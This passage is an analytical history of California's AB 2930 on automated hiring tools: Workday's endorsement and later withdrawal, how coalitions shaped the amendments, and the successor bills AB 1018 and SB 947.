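The Chamber's argument had hardly changed since 2023. *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023), the CalChamber coalition's letter against the earlier bill, had said that discrimination exists whether or not a decision involves technology, and the Chamber repeated the point almost word for word. The business coalition now wanted narrower definitions, fewer opt-out duties and confidential assessments. It also wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer and state law to override local rules. Workday endorsed the bill without these changes, which put it at odds with most organized business.

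The Electronic Frontier Foundation shared the coalition's view that the bill covered too much, but for a different reason. It accepted that some general principles might apply to all such tools, but thought that how to apply them depended heavily on context. It also wanted stronger enforcement than the Chamber did. Tsukayama had defended private lawsuits in 2023 and now criticized the lack of independent audits.

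### The labor and civil-society coalition's requests

A coalition that included SEIU California, TechEquity and Oakland Privacy asked for five changes. Committee staff wrote that the April amendments responded to three of them: the definitions, the notice and explanation rules, and enforcement. The amendments fully met only the request on definitions.

- **Definitions:** The coalition wanted to stop employers from avoiding the law by having a person "rubber stamp" a tool's recommendations. The change to "substantial factor" answered this directly.
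- **Worker management:** The coalition asked Bauer-Kahan to leave out tools for managing current employees. It argued that AI at work can cause many harms besides discrimination, and that different laws and an unequal balance of power apply there. Bauer-Kahan did not make this change.
- **Notice and explanation:** The coalition wanted people to understand how and why AI systems assess them. The amendments required enough information for a person to request an alternative process, but did not yet require an explanation of the decision.
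- **Independent audits:** The coalition asked for unbiased outside auditors and for companies to assess and mitigate all forms of discrimination. The amendments did not provide for outside auditors.
- **Enforcement:** The coalition wanted adequate remedies and assurance that the bill would not weaken existing laws. Bauer-Kahan let the Civil Rights Department bring civil suits and share assessments with public prosecutors. She also added a clause preserving rights under other laws, but did not restore private lawsuits.

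A weak law covering the workplace could make it harder to pass a stronger one later, which may explain the request on worker management even though unions usually want more protection for employees. CWA makes a related complaint about the Workday bills in general, which it sees as an industry attempt to invite regulation that would do little for workers.

The amendments made AB 2930 more demanding for Workday. They widened the threshold, banned offering a discriminatory tool, and required vendors to give each customer a description of its legal duties. Workday still remained on the list of supporters, and Morse praised the bill's "concrete requirements and strong protections" in DanvilleSanRamon's report on the vote.

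This is only weak evidence that Workday accepted the changes. The quotation repeated words from the February announcement, and the California Legislature did not publish an amended text until April 22. Workday may have considered only the original bill when it wrote its letter. Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reported that Workday later cited amendments when it moved from "endorse" to "support if amended".

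## Workday's withdrawal of support and the end of AB 2930

AB 2930 passed the Assembly after the April hearing. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the vote was 9 to 2 in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, 11 to 4 in the Appropriations Committee and 50 to 14 in the full house. AB 331 had never reached a floor vote. The Senate amended AB 2930 five times between June 3 and August 28, but the bill died there without a final vote. At some point during these months, Workday withdrew its endorsement.

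### Workday's change of position

Pluribus News reported that Workday had moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes legislators had made to the bill. Chandler Morse told the outlet that this was "not an outcome we welcome" and that it was "disappointing" to be unable to support the bill. Workday stopped short of opposing it, but Bauer-Kahan had lost an endorsement she had announced on the day she introduced the bill.

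The date Workday withdrew its support is uncertain. Pluribus News reported that the announcement came on a Thursday while the bill was still pending, which puts it between April 16, when Workday was a registered supporter, and August 31, when the bill died. Workday is missing from the list of supporters for a July 2 Senate hearing, which slightly favors a date in May or June. But Microsoft is missing too, and there is no report that Microsoft withdrew.

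The July list also had no category for conditional positions. The California Nurses Association wrote to the committee that it would "support if amended", but it appears under neither support nor opposition. Workday may have sent a similar letter or none.

Morse's quoted remarks do not identify the amendments that Workday disliked. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what the amendments did.

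### The June 24 text

By June 24 the bill differed in many ways from the April version. Senate committee staff called the recent amendments "a reasonable compromise" between the groups that had raised concerns. Some of the changes in the table may date from the amendments of May 16 or June 3.

| Subject | April text | June 24 text | Whom the change answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of discrimination | "Unjustified" treatment or impacts | Discrimination that other laws already prohibit | Business |
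| Risky tools | Ban on tools that resulted in discrimination | Ban on selling or using a tool until the company mitigates any reasonable risk its assessment finds | Civil society |
| Public access to assessments | Trade secrets exempt from records requests | Whole assessments exempt | Business |
| Information for applicants | Notice before the decision | Fuller notice, an explanation afterward and a chance to correct data | Civil society |
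| Employer's own assessment | Required | Not required if the employer uses an unmodified tool as intended and the vendor has assessed and documented it | Probably employers |
| Small employers | Exempt below 25 workers | Exempt below 55 workers | Small businesses |
| Agency that can request assessments | Civil Rights Department, within 7 days | California Privacy Protection Agency, within 30 days | Unclear |

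Businesses had complained that "unjustified" was too vague. Google had asked for "unlawful" instead, arguing that the bill would otherwise create different standards of discrimination for software and people. Under the April text, a prosecutor could perhaps have challenged a score that disadvantaged a protected group even if no existing law prohibited it, but the June text required proof of a violation of existing law. The June text still covered more than intentional bias, because employment law already prohibits some practices with a disparate impact.

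The ban on risky tools, however, became stricter. The April ban required actual discrimination, while the June ban could stop sales before anyone was harmed. Under the June version, if a vendor's assessment found that its applicant score tended to be lower for people over 50 under conditions likely to occur in California, the vendor could not offer the tool to employers until it had mitigated that risk.

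But companies still wrote their own assessments, so a vendor that looked hard for bias might have to withdraw its product while a less careful competitor found none and kept selling.

Businesses got only part of what they wanted from the confidentiality rule. The public could no longer obtain an assessment through a records request, but the privacy agency could still pass it to public prosecutors for use in a lawsuit. Employers also had to give each applicant a summary of the latest assessment. Committee staff worried that companies relied too much on trade-secret claims, and Bauer-Kahan agreed to require any company that withheld information on this ground to notify the people concerned. The July 3 text included this requirement.

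The right to cure still protected companies only from injunctions, not from civil penalties. The California Chamber of Commerce had criticized a similar limit in AB 331.

### The privacy agency's doubts

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law and was already drafting its own rules on automated decisions. AB 2930 would have let the agency request assessments from companies and fine them up to $10,000 a day for missing ones. Only the Civil Rights Department and public attorneys could have sued over other violations.

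The agency's staff thought this was too little. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, warned the agency's board that companies could face two overlapping sets of requirements. Mahoney, the agency's deputy director of policy, recommended supporting the bill if Bauer-Kahan made several changes:

- The agency would gain power to enforce the bill and the option to write rules under parts of it.
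- People could opt out of a tool that played a substantial role in a decision, even if a human also took part.
- The exemptions for cybersecurity technology and for assessments under the public-records law would be narrower.
- A company that had completed an equivalent assessment under another law would not need to do a second one.

The wider opt-out would have changed the bill most for job applicants. Under the June text, an applicant could still ask for an alternative only if the software alone made the decision. Bauer-Kahan told the staff she needed more time to consider their suggestions. The board met on July 16 and did not adopt the recommended position. Consumer Watchdog, a consumer advocacy group, attributed this to "a mix of procedural and substantive grounds".

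### What Workday may have objected to

The wider threshold for coverage is the most likely reason Workday withdrew its support. Bauer-Kahan replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor" in April, so this change could explain a withdrawal at any later date. It also conflicted with Workday's public defense of the narrower threshold.

The main evidence against this explanation is that Workday still supported the bill at the April hearing, but the company may have needed a few weeks to study the amendments.

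The ban on offering certain tools is nearly as plausible an explanation. The June version was stricter than the April one because a "reasonable risk" in the vendor's own assessment was enough to stop sales.

Two other June changes moved work and legal risk from employers to vendors. An employer that used a tool as intended could rely on the vendor's assessment, so that might be the only assessment done. The vendor also had to give each customer the results. Workday, which was defending the Mobley lawsuit, had good reason to worry about thousands of customers holding its analysis of how a product might discriminate. The public-records exemption would not have prevented a plaintiff from seeking that analysis in court. But many customers would have welcomed less work, and Workday might have used that as a selling point.

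These changes could explain the withdrawal only if Workday acted after June 24 or had seen the amendments in advance. Workday probably did not object to the word "unlawful" or the new confidentiality rule, since both reduced its exposure.

### The positions on July 2

Committee staff listed 13 supporters and 26 opponents for the Senate Judiciary hearing on July 2. The supporters included no companies and were mostly consumer, civil-rights and workers' groups, including Consumer Reports, the Greenlining Institute, Equal Rights Advocates, Legal Aid at Work and the California Employment Lawyers Association.

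Several of them had earlier made their support conditional on amendments. Worker, consumer and civil-rights organizations wrote to Bauer-Kahan on April 3 with a "support, if amended" position (Consumer Reports, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2024). TechEquity and the Center for Democracy and Technology had also asked for amendments in April and now supported the bill. If Workday had withdrawn its support by July, the bill had lost Workday's backing but gained that of these groups.

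Consumer Reports approved of changes to the bill, including the definition of "substantial factor", better notice, the right to an explanation and to correct data, and the ban on risky tools. Of these changes, Workday seems most likely to have disliked the definition and the ban. Consumer Reports still wanted a stronger bill, because its side had not won a requirement for independent audits or a right to bring private lawsuits. The nurses' association was still asking Bauer-Kahan to exclude tools used on people after they were hired.

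Most of the opponents were businesses and trade associations. Separate coalitions from health care, finance and insurance each asked for an exemption, arguing that other laws already regulated their industries. Committee staff answered that AB 2930 would add to existing law without weakening it. This was reassuring for people who relied on existing protections, but it didn't address the industries' objection to following two sets of rules. The Consumer Technology Association objected that companies would have to assess "any" covered tool, even one that posed no significant risk.

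Google's objections were partly out of date by the hearing, because its letter quoted the old definition of discrimination. Bauer-Kahan had accepted Google's proposal to add the word "unlawful" but not its proposal to cover a tool only if discrimination "results" from it. The June definition still covered a tool that "contributes to" discrimination. Google accepted that the law could require impact assessments, governance programs and transparency, and punish companies that neglected them. Its main objection was to a separate ban on discrimination by software, because it thought existing civil-rights law should handle such discrimination.

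ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also opposed the bill. The committee's analysis doesn't give either group's reasons. EFF's earlier objections, to uniform standards and to the lack of independent audits, still applied to the June text.

The ACLU's reasons are harder to establish. The national ACLU had criticized Workday's draft for not allowing private lawsuits, and AB 2930 still did not allow them. ACLU California Action may also have disliked the confidentiality rule and the narrower definition of discrimination. These are inferences, and the California organization may have had other reasons.

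The list does not reliably show who had changed sides. The California Chamber and TechNet, which opposed the bill in April, are missing from the July list of opponents, and SEIU California is not on either list. It is unlikely that all three had lost interest in the bill.

### The August amendments and the inactive file

The bill cleared the Senate's committees and was amended twice more, on August 15 and August 28. The August 15 text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024), still dealt with "automated decision tools". After the August 28 amendments, the bill's title was "Automated decision systems", according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

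The late amendments probably also narrowed the bill to employment. Vensure's *California Update*, a notice to employers from a human-resources company, lists "scope reduction" among the reasons the bill failed and describes the bill as covering decisions that affect employees. This is limited evidence, because a company writing for employers might have mentioned only the part of the bill that mattered to them. A bill limited to employment would have covered banks, insurers and hospitals only as employers. It would still have covered Workday's main customers, but the housing and consumer advocates who had joined in June would have lost much of what they supported.

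On August 31, the Senate moved AB 2930 to its inactive file at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. The inactive file holds bills that are ready for a floor vote but whose backers do not want to bring them up. August 31 was the last day of the two-year session, so the move killed the bill.

Umberg may have made the request on Bauer-Kahan's behalf, since an Assembly bill needs a senator to handle it on the Senate floor. The request therefore does not show that he opposed the bill. A year later, after Bauer-Kahan announced that she would hold her next bill, another senator formally requested the same step for it.

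Vensure also cited legislative inactivity and controversy over the bill's requirements, but this describes the outcome more than it explains it. Bauer-Kahan's reasons in 2024 are unclear. The bill had passed the Assembly comfortably but still faced opposition from large, well-organized industries, and the late amendments left little time to rebuild agreement.

No available account links the bill's failure to Workday. The withdrawal may have hurt the bill, because Bauer-Kahan had used corporate support to answer the claim that the technology industry could not accept it. But Workday was only one company, and hospitals, banks and insurers opposed the bill for reasons that did not depend on Workday's position. The bill also continued through the Senate until the final day, which would be surprising if Workday's support had been essential and had been withdrawn by June.

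### AB 1018, SB 7 and SB 947

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018. This time the bill had outside sponsors, SEIU California and TechEquity Action, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025). The Assembly passed it 50 to 16, and two Senate committees approved it. CalMatters (2025) reported that in September Bauer-Kahan held the bill until the following year to allow more time to negotiate with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the technology industry's concerns.

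AB 1018 returned in August 2026 in a much narrower form. According to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the bill no longer required developers to complete impact assessments or undergo outside audits. Developers mainly had to give employers instructions and technical information, and several of the employers' duties applied only when a decision went against the person concerned. The council acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because of its compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits.

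AB 1018 almost certainly died when the session ended on August 31, 2026. As of September 12, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* was an August 30 order that made the bill ready for a Senate floor vote. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, does not include it among the important AI measures that passed. Because 2026 was the second year of the session, Bauer-Kahan or another legislator would have to start again with a new bill.

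Labor groups had more success with separate bills on managing workers, an area some of them had asked Bauer-Kahan to leave out of AB 2930. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used for decisions other than hiring and to keep a list of those systems (California Legislature, *SB 7 (McNerney)*, 2025). Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

McNerney's next version, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and the California Chamber led the opposition, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) reported that unions had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign he ran, and that he signed seven.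 EFF, which had opposed AB 2930, welcomed the new law, which Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026) listed among the year's victories.

From July 1, 2027, SB 947 will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files or peer reviews. The employer must give the worker a written notice that describes the data used and provides a person to contact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). These rules do not cover the scoring of job applicants, which was central to the debate over Workday's products. They could affect employers that use Workday's AI agents for performance reviews, if the results lead to discipline or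 dismissal.

It is unclear whether Workday took a position on any of these three bills. Its reasons for backing AB 2930 in February 2024 may not have applied to the 2025 version of AB 1018, which included the outside audits that Workday's preferred approach had left out. The 2026 version dropped those audits, but also the developer impact assessments that Workday had long promoted.
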